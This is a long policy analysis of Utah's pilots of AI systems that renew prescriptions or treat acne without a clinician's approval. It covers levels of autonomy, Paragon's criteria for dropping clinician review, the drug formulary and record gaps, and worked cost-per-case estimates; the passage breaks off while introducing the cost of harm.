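# Clinical services run by AI without a clinician: the cost case, the conditions regulators set, and the evidence on reliability

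## What it means to remove the clinician, and who proposes it

Autonomous care is a medical service that an AI system delivers to a patient without a clinician approving the individual decision. Most AI in American medicine instead drafts notes, finds studies or suggests a dose, and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist decides what to do with the result. Some policy groups, companies and officials now argue that for certain tasks this approval costs more than it is worth, because clinicians are expensive and scarce, and that the law should no longer require it. Utah is testing autonomous care on real patients. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists the pilots by company: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August.

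### One prescription renewal, reviewed at different times

When a patient who has long taken the same blood-pressure tablet runs low, she or her pharmacy ordinarily asks the clinic for more, and a clinician checks her record and authorises the renewal. In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system does this job. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the rules. The system must verify the medication, screen for new side effects, check for drug interactions and allergies, and assess whether the drug still works. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. The pilot's three phases differ in when a physician reviews the result.

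In Phase One, a physician reads each of the AI's decisions and must approve it before it goes to the pharmacy. This is called pre-issuance review, and it puts a human in the loop, meaning that no AI decision takes effect without a clinician's approval. If the system misses that the woman's ankles have begun to swell, a known side effect of some blood-pressure drugs, the physician can stop the renewal before it is issued.

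In Phase Two, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a clinician checks it soon afterwards, which is called retrospective review. If the reviewer disagrees, the woman may already have collected the tablets and taken several, so somebody has to contact her. Her renewal already counts as autonomous care, even though a clinician checks it later.

Phase Three keeps retrospective review but applies it to a random sample of renewals. If reviewers read, for illustration, one renewal in twenty, there is a 95% chance that no clinician reads a given patient's renewal. Sampling can expose a fault in the system and so protect later patients, but it does little for that patient.

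In every phase, the AI can also escalate a case to a clinician. It must do so when the case falls outside its guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. Escalation works only when a person or the system notices a problem. If the woman does not connect her ankle symptoms with her tablets, and the system does not ask the right question, her case will not be escalated.

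People describe these arrangements loosely. The Utah Department of Commerce calls Phase Three of the Utah pilot semi-autonomous. In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, described the same pilot as providing renewals "without any human involvement", although physicians were reviewing every renewal at the time. Asking when clinicians review cases, and what share they review, is safer than relying on these labels.

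### Levels of autonomy

In the same report, PHTI uses more careful terms, sorting tools by how much a clinician oversees them, with blood-pressure treatment as the example. The report grew out of a November 2025 workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies.

| Level | What happens | Status, according to PHTI |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | A device displays blood-pressure trends; the clinician reads them and decides whether to change the medication | Most existing tools are at Level 1 or 2 |
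| 2, semi-autonomous | The AI recommends a change, or escalates a reading that is out of range; the clinician must approve | As above |
| 3, supervised autonomy | The AI instructs the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm; clinicians intervene only if a reading crosses a safety threshold | Limited in practice |
| 4, full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight | Hypothetical |

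Level 3 is the first level without a human in the loop. Phase One in Utah is Level 2, and the later phases are closest to Level 3, though the match is inexact because PHTI's scale has no separate category for retrospective review. The numbering also isn't standard. The Cicero Institute, a policy group that drafts model state laws, uses "L3" for full autonomy, which is PHTI's Level 4. PHTI's word "hypothetical" applies to prescribing, but software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image is already in use.

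PHTI says evidence is building for Levels 3 and 4, but the randomised trials it cites tested Level 1 and 2 tools, in which a clinician still made the decision. These trials found better adherence to treatment guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure. For Level 3, PHTI points to pilots of autonomous coaching. The trial it cites there gave people lifestyle guidance, not drugs, and had no comparison group. None of this is direct evidence about what happens when the clinician stops approving doses.

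### Four terms for judging performance

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A tool that flags 90 of 100 diseased eyes and clears 80 of 100 healthy ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Developers can usually raise one by moving the threshold for a flag, but this lowers the other.

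The concordance rate is the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician agrees with the AI. Utah has invited its medical board to look at concordance in the Doctronic pilot. The rate is easy to collect, but people can easily read too much into it, since a doctor and an AI can agree on a mistake and the rate does not measure how serious the disagreements were. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that concordance alone does not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

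In law, the standard of care is the level of care a reasonable clinician would give, and courts judge negligence against it. People in this debate also use the term for the care patients usually get. PHTI does so when it recommends comparing AI with "current standards of care". Its workshop participants meant the access and outcomes patients have now, and they noted that only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend.

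### Devices are federal, medical practice is state

American law treats products and practitioners separately. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device. The states regulate the practice of medicine by licensing doctors and nurses, defining what each may do, and disciplining them. An AI that reads a retinal photograph looks like a device, but one that questions a patient and then renews her prescription also looks like a practitioner.

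The FDA modelled its approach to software on hardware such as glucose monitors and pacemakers, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Leonard Davis Institute of Health Economics (Penn LDI). That approach suits a tool with one narrow task better than it suits a generative model, because the same generative model can interpret laboratory results, dose drugs and counsel patients.

The current pilots depend on exceptions to the law. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's waiver is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract under which the state does not enforce named rules against a company for a limited period, provided the company meets certain conditions. A state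 cannot waive federal law, so the FDA could still stop a pilot that Utah has approved. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would make the need for both approvals explicit by allowing an AI to prescribe only if the state and the FDA had each authorised it (*Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA approved drugs*).

### Paragon's three criteria

The central proposal comes from the Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI*, published in 2024. Paragon favours market competition in health care, and its main reason is cost: a service that needs no clinician sheds a sizeable expense. It accepts that some systems will need clinician oversight, for example where they hallucinate, that is, produce false statements. But it recommends that regulators not require a clinician's assistance when a system can show empirically:

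- accuracy, or patient outcomes where those suit the application better, at least equal to the average for clinicians performing the same function;
- no increase in health risks compared with a clinician performing that function;
- output that the patient can understand and act on without further explanation from a physician.

The proposal would end the requirement to involve a doctor, but clinics could still choose to keep theirs involved. The principle is sensible, because requiring software to be perfect could leave patients with a worse alternative. But a regulator could not apply the proposal as written, because each criterion leaves a large choice open.

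Comparing an AI system with the average clinician requires deciding which clinicians to count. For a retinal photograph, they might be retina specialists, all ophthalmologists, or the family doctors whom many patients see instead, and a system could do better than one group and worse than another. Participants in the PHTI workshop wanted a local baseline, which for some patients means no care at all. The average may also be unknown. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania who supports autonomous AI, told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that "we don't have a good handle" on how often doctors misdiagnose.

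Even when the comparison group is clear, a system can pass a test of accuracy while missing more sick people than clinicians do. In a group of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease, clinicians with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would classify 900 people correctly and miss 5 of the sick. A system with 60% sensitivity and 92% specificity would classify 904 correctly but miss 20 of the sick, four times as many.

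That system might fail the second criterion, depending on which harms count. A renewal tool could make fewer interaction errors than doctors do but miss more patients whose kidneys are failing. A regulator would have to decide whether to add the harms together or check each kind separately, and how to weigh one stroke against many rashes. The regulator would also need a margin and a number of cases, and Paragon gives neither. If 1,000 renewals caused no serious injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

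The comparison also depends on how "same function" is defined. If the function is authorising another ninety days of a tablet, the comparison covers little beyond wrong authorisations. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, takes the wider view that each refill calls for a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians adds that a doctor can spot a worsening condition when handling a refill request. A doctor who notices that a patient has lost weight while renewing the tablet may prevent a harm that a count of renewal errors would not include.

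The third criterion in Paragon's summary is that output must be "deemed to be comprehensible and actionable", but the paper gives nobody the job of judging this. A message that is clear to a fluent English speaker of forty may confuse a man of eighty-five with early dementia, and an average comprehension score would hide his difficulty. "See an eye specialist within a month" is clear, but a patient with no specialist within reach cannot act on it. The criterion also covers only the information the patient receives, although a renewal depends just as much on the information the patient gives, as the case of the woman with the swollen ankles shows.

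### Who else wants this, and who objects

Paragon argues mainly from cost, while other supporters point to a shortage of staff. In MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*, Devin Mann and Paul Testa, two informatics leaders at that New York hospital system, predict that in about five years AI will adjust blood-pressure drugs with no human in the loop. In NYU's program, a person still approves the changes. Testa says patients now take six to nine months to reach their target pressure, largely because each small adjustment waits for another contact with the clinic. Mann says the staff to deliver recommended care do not exist: "We're never going to hire 50,000 dietitians." On that argument, AI would provide care that nobody provides today, rather than replace a doctor's visit and save its price.

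Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania makes a similar case in an interview with Penn LDI. He says that if AI only helps clinicians work faster, the supply of clinicians still limits capacity, so expanding it requires AI that replaces them. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), which he wrote with Robert Wachter and Emanuel, proposes a federal licence for such systems. The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, would instead have each state license the AI's service as it licenses a provider. Paragon hopes and expects that AI devices will compete for patients nationwide, because states do not license devices. Under Cicero's bill, however, a fully autonomous service would need a licence in every state that passed it.

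Emanuel and a different group of co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026). They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects the AI makes care worse. For example, if the AI errs once in 1,000 cases and the doctor wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions, then in every 1,000 cases the doctor can remove one error but will add about ten. This assumes the AI is that accurate with real patients, and the physician Eric Topol objected that the underlying studies did not come from real-world medicine. Emanuel concedes that few did. Southwick notes that two of the co-authors have a commercial interest. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs the virtual-care company Curai Health.

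Doctors' organisations have their own interests, and Paragon predicted that groups whose revenue was at risk would object. The American Medical Association (AMA) is the most firmly opposed. Under its June 2026 policies, AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". The American College of Physicians is slightly less opposed. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, but even then it wants "appropriate physician oversight", which could mean anything from reviewing a sample of cases to approving every one.

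In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but that reason applies only to Phase One.

State boards elsewhere may soon have to take a position. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026), their national body, formed a working group in May to draft recommendations on AI in medical practice. By December it was pressing for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Each state's board will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

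## Choosing the task and setting its limits

A licensing board or state agency has to decide what an AI system may do before it asks how accurate the system is. Utah started with prescription renewals because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office, which belongs to the state's commerce department and negotiates the pilots, says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or harm that is harder to undo. So far it has excluded controlled substances, emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable.

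### What makes a task suitable

A task is better suited to autonomous care when the system can work from structured inputs, which are facts supplied in a fixed form, such as a drug name, a dose or a kidney test result. Assessing chest pain is less suited because it relies on the patient's own account, which may leave out an important detail, and because each question depends on the last answer.

A system is also easier to test if it chooses from a fixed set of outputs. A renewal tool can only renew, refuse or escalate, so testers can work out in advance what each mistake would look like. A chatbot that composes its own advice can make mistakes that testers did not anticipate.

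Any harm from errors in the task should be slow or reversible, so that somebody has time to notice and correct them. For example, taking a slightly weak cholesterol tablet for another ninety days will do most people little damage. But people can also overlook slow harm. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

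A clinician also has to be available for cases the system cannot handle, and the company should have no reason to hold those cases back. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. That is hard to achieve when the company pays for a doctor's time on each escalated case.

Renewals clearly have a closed set of outputs. Whether they meet the other conditions depends on the drug and on where the system gets its information.

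### The Doctronic renewal, step by step

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* and the state's licensing division still has "draft" in its heading, but the parties signed it in October 2025. It incorporates the company's own protocol, which works as follows:

1. **Identity.** The patient opens a free account and proves who she is through an outside firm that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks. This stops one person from opening several accounts to collect several supplies.
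2. **Label.** She photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software matches the name to her identity and reads the drug and dose.
3. **Dispensing record.** The system queries Surescripts, a national network that carries prescriptions and pharmacy histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
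4. **Medical history.** The system asks about eight things: the exact drug, dose and route; the condition it treats; whether it is working; new side effects; other medicines and supplements; recent changes in health, including whether she has had the monitoring blood tests she needs; allergies; and symptoms linked to the drug or the condition.
5. **Decision.** The system applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to approve the renewal or escalate the case.
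6. **Pharmacy.** An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy she chose, marked as coming from an AI. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician checks it before it goes out.

The early steps rely on documents, but most of the medical history relies on what the patient says. High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so a patient may report that her blood-pressure tablet is working when she has not measured her blood pressure for a year. The pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026) published the objection that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug.

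The dispensing record also has gaps. According to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Salt Lake Tribune that the database connects to about 95% of pharmacies. That is good coverage of prescriptions, but the database would not normally show supermarket purchases of ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in a patient who takes a blood thinner.

If the software cannot read the label or match the name, the protocol has the system tell the patient that it cannot help and give her an email address for technical support. She can ask for a physician at any point, but the system does not send her to one automatically. This is a weakness because some of these patients will be old, ill or bad at taking photographs, and may have only a few tablets left.

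### A list of 192 drugs

Doctronic's system may renew only drugs on its formulary, the closed list attached to the agreement. The signed version has 192 entries, including blood-pressure tablets, statins, inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants, diabetes tablets, blood thinners and dementia drugs, as well as over-the-counter vitamins and laxatives. The state says the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, called the list "very conservative" in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. He hopes to add drugs such as GLP-1s, the injectable diabetes and weight-loss medicines, once the system has proved safe.

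The list is less conservative than that suggests. It leaves out warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which all need regular blood tests, but includes levothyroxine, even though doctors ordinarily check thyroid levels in people who take it. It also includes spironolactone, a heart drug that can push potassium dangerously high, and ketorolac, a strong painkiller that American labelling limits to five days' use, although the system issues renewals for at least 30 days. The system may well refuse to renew ketorolac under its built-in guidelines, but that safeguard would depend on the software's judgement rather than the list.

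The entries also name drugs without giving a form or strength. Hydrocortisone, for example, is listed for both inflammation and adrenal insufficiency. The skin cream is mild, but the tablets replace a hormone that people with adrenal insufficiency cannot live without, and a few missed days can kill them. For these patients, wrongly refusing a renewal could be more dangerous than wrongly approving one. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the company's public version of the list, has the same problem. It excludes injectables but gives Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection, as a brand name for one of its entries. A regulator drawing up such a list should specify the form, dose range and condition, because the risk depends on all three.

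### How much of the patient's record the AI needs

Critics of the pilot objected that the AI did not have the patient's full electronic health record. The AI office responded on 6 May in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It accepted that a Surescripts history is only a record of what pharmacies supplied, and it listed what may be missing:

- laboratory results, such as kidney function in someone taking metformin for diabetes, or liver enzymes in someone taking a statin;
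- trends in blood pressure and heart rate, which can show that a dose has become too strong;
- diagnoses the patient may not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a pregnancy;
- allergies and reactions, including a reaction to a single dose;
- hospital and specialist notes, which may show that a doctor stopped the drug or changed the dose;
- clinicians' own concerns, for instance that a patient is not taking the tablets.

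Suppose a hospital doctor stopped a woman's blood-pressure tablet last month because her ankles had swollen. Her old prescription could still look active in the pharmacy data, and the system may renew it unless she mentions the change.

The office considered three options and chose Option B. Option A would have let the AI renew a drug only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician on the first or second visit. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient declined. Option C would have left the pilot unchanged.

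Its main concern about Option A was access. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and said a strict rule might shut out the people the pilot could help most. But Option A offered those patients a free appointment as a substitute for a record, so only those who could not or would not take the appointment would have lost the service. The bigger drawback would have been the use of clinicians' time, which the pilot is meant to save.

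The office also argued that records would add little safety, because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which they matter most. But the formulary includes drugs that the office itself gave as examples, namely metformin, several statins, and the antidepressants that can be risky in bipolar disorder. Later in the same memorandum, the office asked for laboratory results before Doctronic renews certain other drugs on the formulary.

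Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than an AI's, so it would be odd to hold an AI to a standard that the existing system ignores. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In most states, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Utah allows 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed.

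The comparison has limits. An emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic's system may repeatedly issue 90-day supplies. The agreement caps the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, but gives no figure. A covering doctor who skims a request can usually open the chart if something looks odd. The office admits that good national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are scarce, so nobody knows how low the ordinary standard is.

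The office itself concedes that emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her, while an AI that communicates by text has neither advantage. It writes that long-term records matter most in chronic disease, because the prescriber must judge whether a dose still suits a patient whose kidneys, blood pressure or mood may have changed. Doctronic's pilot covers chronic disease, and the office therefore calls the comparison "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model".

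It also relied on physician review during the first phase. That protection was temporary and weaker than it sounds. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians judged whether renewals were appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never obtained a kidney test, the physician reviewing its notes would not have one either.

Turning patients away also does harm. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, in which he includes being unable to afford the drug.

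Option B is reasonable for an allergy tablet but weak for a drug whose safety depends on a recent test. For such a drug, the better rule is to require that test's result before renewal, whether or not Doctronic has the rest of the record.

### Extra conditions for riskier drugs

The office moved towards such a rule in the last part of the memorandum, after members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards criticised particular drugs on the list.

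| Drugs | What the office proposed in May 2026 | What the state's FAQ reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the formulary | Flecainide removed |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Before each renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and escalate on any "yes". Limit the first fill to 30 days. Require a physician visit at about day 90, reviews twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file | No change listed |
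| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Ban autonomous renewal of short tapering courses. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter | No change listed |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a basic blood chemistry panel on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 | No change listed |

These are sensible precautions. Flecainide can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and chlorthalidone can upset the balance of salts in the blood without the patient feeling it. But the office based its proposals more on the complaints it had received than on the pharmacology. The memorandum does not name ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the formulary, though its bleeding risk is similar to clopidogrel's. The office also proposed nothing for hydrochlorothiazide and furosemide, which can disturb blood salts much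 as chlorthalidone does. The visits would take up some of the clinician time that the pilot is meant to save, which matters for any estimate of its cost.

Utah has clearly adopted only the removal of flecainide. Its FAQ page lists three changes to Doctronic's contract: that removal, a new rule for when each group of drugs may leave the first phase, and the removal of butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, which the May memorandum had not mentioned. The page lists no changes on laboratory tests, physician visits or access to records. Doctronic's undated public list no longer has butalbital but still includes flecainide, so either that list is out of date or the two removals happened at different times.

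The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the medical board, suggests wider changes. Under "pilot enhancements" it lists improved requirements for health records and continuity of care, and a clarified process for certain drugs. The slides are also undated and do not give the terms of these changes. Some version of Option B and the screening questions may therefore be in force, but neither document shows whether a missing blood test now stops Doctronic's system from renewing apixaban.

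### Narrower pilots

Utah set tighter limits on Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. The system handles only maintenance medicines, such as SSRI antidepressants, and may not start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system also may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Doctronic's formulary also includes SSRIs, but its agreement describes the triggers for escalation in general terms, such as clinical complexity or conflicting information. Legion's named triggers are easier to test, because an examiner can pose as a patient with each problem and see whether the system stops.

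How quickly a case reaches a clinician matters as much as what triggers the review. Urgent reviews at Legion are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That may be adequate for a question about nausea, but a patient who discloses suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening needs help well before Monday, so the service also has to connect her to a crisis line or emergency care.

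August AI, a health companion app, has permission to run a third renewal pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the pilot had not begun by 8 October 2026. Under the same basic rule the state applies to Doctronic and Legion, the AI may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed.

Nolla Health's acne service goes further because its AI assesses new patients and starts treatment. It works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. The drugs are creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The system blocks or escalates anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

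Limiting an AI to renewals does not by itself make the task low-risk. Someone whose kidneys are failing may notice nothing during another 90 days on rivaroxaban until she bleeds. A poor choice among Nolla's creams usually leads to irritated skin or acne that does not improve, and the patient can see both. Nolla's system can still make mistakes that a renewal tool cannot, such as taking another skin disease for acne, and it depends on the patient to say whether she is pregnant. Utah says that starting treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing it, and it scrutinises pilots that start treatment more heavily.

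## Working out what is saved on each case

The main argument for removing the clinician is cost, but a clinician's decision costs much more for some tasks than for others. An office visit may take 15 minutes of a doctor's time, plus a room and a receptionist. A clinic can often handle a routine prescription renewal in a few minutes, so using an AI for that saves much less.

### Why Paragon expects autonomy to save money

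The Paragon Health Institute doubts that AI will lower prices just by making clinics more efficient. It puts administrative labour at 15–30% of American health costs, and it cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could cut 50–75% of the manual work of prior authorisation, in which a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. But insurers and Medicare mostly set their payment rates beforehand, so a clinic that does its paperwork in half the time usually keeps the savings.

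Paragon is also cautious about savings from better diagnosis. Catching a cancer early may spare one patient an expensive treatment, but someone has to pay to scan everyone else. Suppose a programme scans 1,000 people at $100 each and finds two cancers early, saving $30,000 on each. It spends $100,000 to save $60,000, which adds $40,000 to the cost of health care, though the scans may be well worth it for those two patients.

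Paragon considers autonomous care more promising because it takes the clinician's pay out of the service altogether. It cites average pay in 2023 of $265,000 for a primary care doctor and $382,000 for a specialist. Serving one more patient with software also costs little. A clinic may have to double its staff to double its visits, while a company can run the same program for twice as many people with a little more computing power. Paragon calls all this a hypothesis that awaits validation.

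A low marginal cost helps only when many patients share the fixed costs, such as engineering, insurance and reporting to the state. Doctronic's pilot received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, according to company data published by the Utah radio station KUER and summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If the fixed costs were $1 million, for illustration, they would come to about $430 per request at that volume and $1 per request at a million requests.

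Paragon's example of Forward, a primary care company, shows the risk. Forward built walk-in booths called CarePods that used AI for screening and diagnosis, and it reserved doctors for about 5% of the care. It had to build and maintain every booth before it knew how many patients would come. The company closed in November 2024.

### Rising wages and too few doctors

Economists have an older explanation for why care gets more expensive, known as Baumol's cost disease. When factories produce more per worker, they can raise wages, and hospitals then have to do the same or lose staff. If each nurse still looks after the same number of patients, the same care costs more per patient. Miller (2024), in *Testimony of Brian J. Miller*, told a congressional committee that automation could counter this effect. Miller practises hospital medicine at Johns Hopkins and is a fellow of the American Enterprise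 Institute, a free-market think tank.

The productivity figures fit his account. Miller reports that output per worker in private community hospitals has been flat or falling since at least 2000. For outpatient care, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) cites federal data showing that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, equipment and other inputs combined, fell by 13.2% between 1987 and 2020. Over the same period, it rose by 26.2% in private business outside farming.

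The cost disease cannot fully explain how much Americans pay for health care, though. German clinics face the same pressure on wages, yet Paragon cites a study in which American doctors earned more than twice as much as German ones on average. Paragon also blames hospital mergers, which leave patients with fewer places to go. AI might undercut those high prices, but other reforms might also lower them.

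Miller expects gains both from tools that help clinicians and from tools that work alone. Alon Bergman argues that only substitution expands capacity, and told Penn LDI that helping clinicians work faster cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. The claim about the shortfall is too strong arithmetically. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The country has roughly a million physicians, so the gap would close in theory if AI helped each of them see 9% more patients.

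Bergman's argument is stronger on burnout, which higher patient volumes can make worse, and on places with no doctors. A rural health centre that has lost its last physician has nobody for AI to speed up. But substitution is also limited, because clinicians must take the cases that the AI escalates. If an AI escalates 28% of its cases, and each takes as long as an ordinary case, the same clinicians can cover at most 3.6 times as many patients. The limit is lower if the escalated cases are the hard ones.

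### A worked example

A simple formula gives the cost of one request to an autonomous service:

**cost per case = platform cost + (share reviewed × cost of a review) + (share escalated × cost of a visit)**

The figures below are illustrative. They are based on a platform cost of $4, which is Doctronic's fee, and a visit cost of $39, the price of a Doctronic video consultation in the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The other assumptions are that the AI escalates 28% of requests and that a review costs $5. At the salary Paragon cites and 2,000 working hours a year, $5 pays for a little over two minutes of a primary care doctor's time.

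| | Doctors review every case | Doctors review 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Reviews | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Visits for escalated cases | $10.92 | $10.92 |
| **Total** | **$19.92** | **$15.42** |

Ending most of the review saves $4.50 a case. If the AI replaces a $100 office visit, the service already saves about $80 with a doctor reading every case, which is nearly 95% of the possible saving. This weakens Paragon's argument for tasks like renewals, because Paragon counts the whole cost of a visit as the cost of requiring a clinician, even though a clinician's approval can take two minutes.

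Escalation costs far more than review. On these figures, cutting the escalation rate from 28% to about 16% would save as much as ending 90% of reviews. That gives a company a strong reason to escalate less, which is safe only if the cases it stops escalating don't need a doctor.

A safer way to save money is to spend a little more on review. If a doctor reviews each escalated case for $5 before anyone books a visit, and can settle half of them without a visit, the extra reviews cost $1.40 per request and avoid $5.46 in visits, a net saving of about $4. A regulator could get almost the same saving this way as by ending most review, and more patients would have a doctor look at their case.

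### What the $4 fee covers

Doctronic charges $4, but its costs may be quite different. Medical Economics reports that, according to the company, the fee covers identity verification and the retrieval of medical records while the programme grows. By that description, it does not cover the doctors who review renewals, the malpractice policy or the development of the AI. Doctronic also bears the cost of free video visits for patients whose requests the AI does not clear. It charges participating pharmacies nothing.

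If the illustrative figures are roughly right, the company takes in $4 and spends almost $20 on each request under full review. A start-up can run at a loss while it looks for customers, so a regulator should not treat its opening price as evidence of what the service costs. Doctronic's executives expect the cost to fall, and suggest that insurance might cover it or patients might pay a low annual membership. According to Nonalgorithmic, the price was still $4 in November 2026.

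The fee also seems inconsistent with the signed agreement, in which Doctronic promised to pay for identity verification and not to charge users for it or for checking their prescription label.

### What the patient would have done otherwise

The $80 saving applies only when the patient would otherwise have seen a doctor, which is often not the case. Doctronic's own proposal, part of the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If such a renewal takes three minutes, it costs about $7 in salary for a primary care doctor and less for a nurse.

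| Without the AI, the patient would have had | Assumed cost | With every AI case reviewed | With 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office visit | $100 | $80.08 saved | $84.58 saved |
| A video visit | $39 | $19.08 saved | $23.58 saved |
| A renewal taking three minutes of her doctor's time | $7 | $12.92 extra | $8.42 extra |
| No renewal | $0 | $19.92 extra | $15.42 extra |

The AI costs more than the three-minute renewal, whether or not anybody reviews its work. It can also use more clinician time. If each escalated case takes a 15-minute visit, a 28% escalation rate uses an average of 4.2 minutes of clinician time per request, compared with three minutes under the old arrangement. Doctronic's doctors spend that time, while the patient's own clinic saves the original three minutes.

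When the patient would otherwise have had no renewal, the AI necessarily adds to spending, and any benefit has to come from better health. Supporters describe this case when they say AI will provide care that nobody provides today. Providing that care may be the best reason to have the service, but Paragon makes a different argument.

Some users would otherwise have made a $100 visit. If the rest would have had a $7 renewal, the service breaks even when the first group makes up about 9% of users, or 14% if doctors review every case. Utah could estimate this share by asking each patient what they would have done without the AI. The agreement requires monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepts and denies and how often physicians agree, but it does not list what patients would have done otherwise.

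A single office visit can also replace many AI renewals. A doctor can renew four drugs for a year at one appointment, whereas Doctronic's system issues at most 90 days' supply at a time. A patient on four drugs would need 16 AI renewals a year, which would cost about $247 if 10% were reviewed and each renewal counted as a separate request. For stable patients, longer prescriptions may be cheaper than any AI service. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how annual refills can save physicians two hours a day.

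### Adding the cost of harm

The formula so far leaves out the added cost of mistakes, which is the extra chance of an injury, compared with the arrangement the AI replaces, multiplied by the average cost of that injury. This added cost is negative if the AI is safer, for instance because it always asks about drug interactions and a hurried doctor does not.

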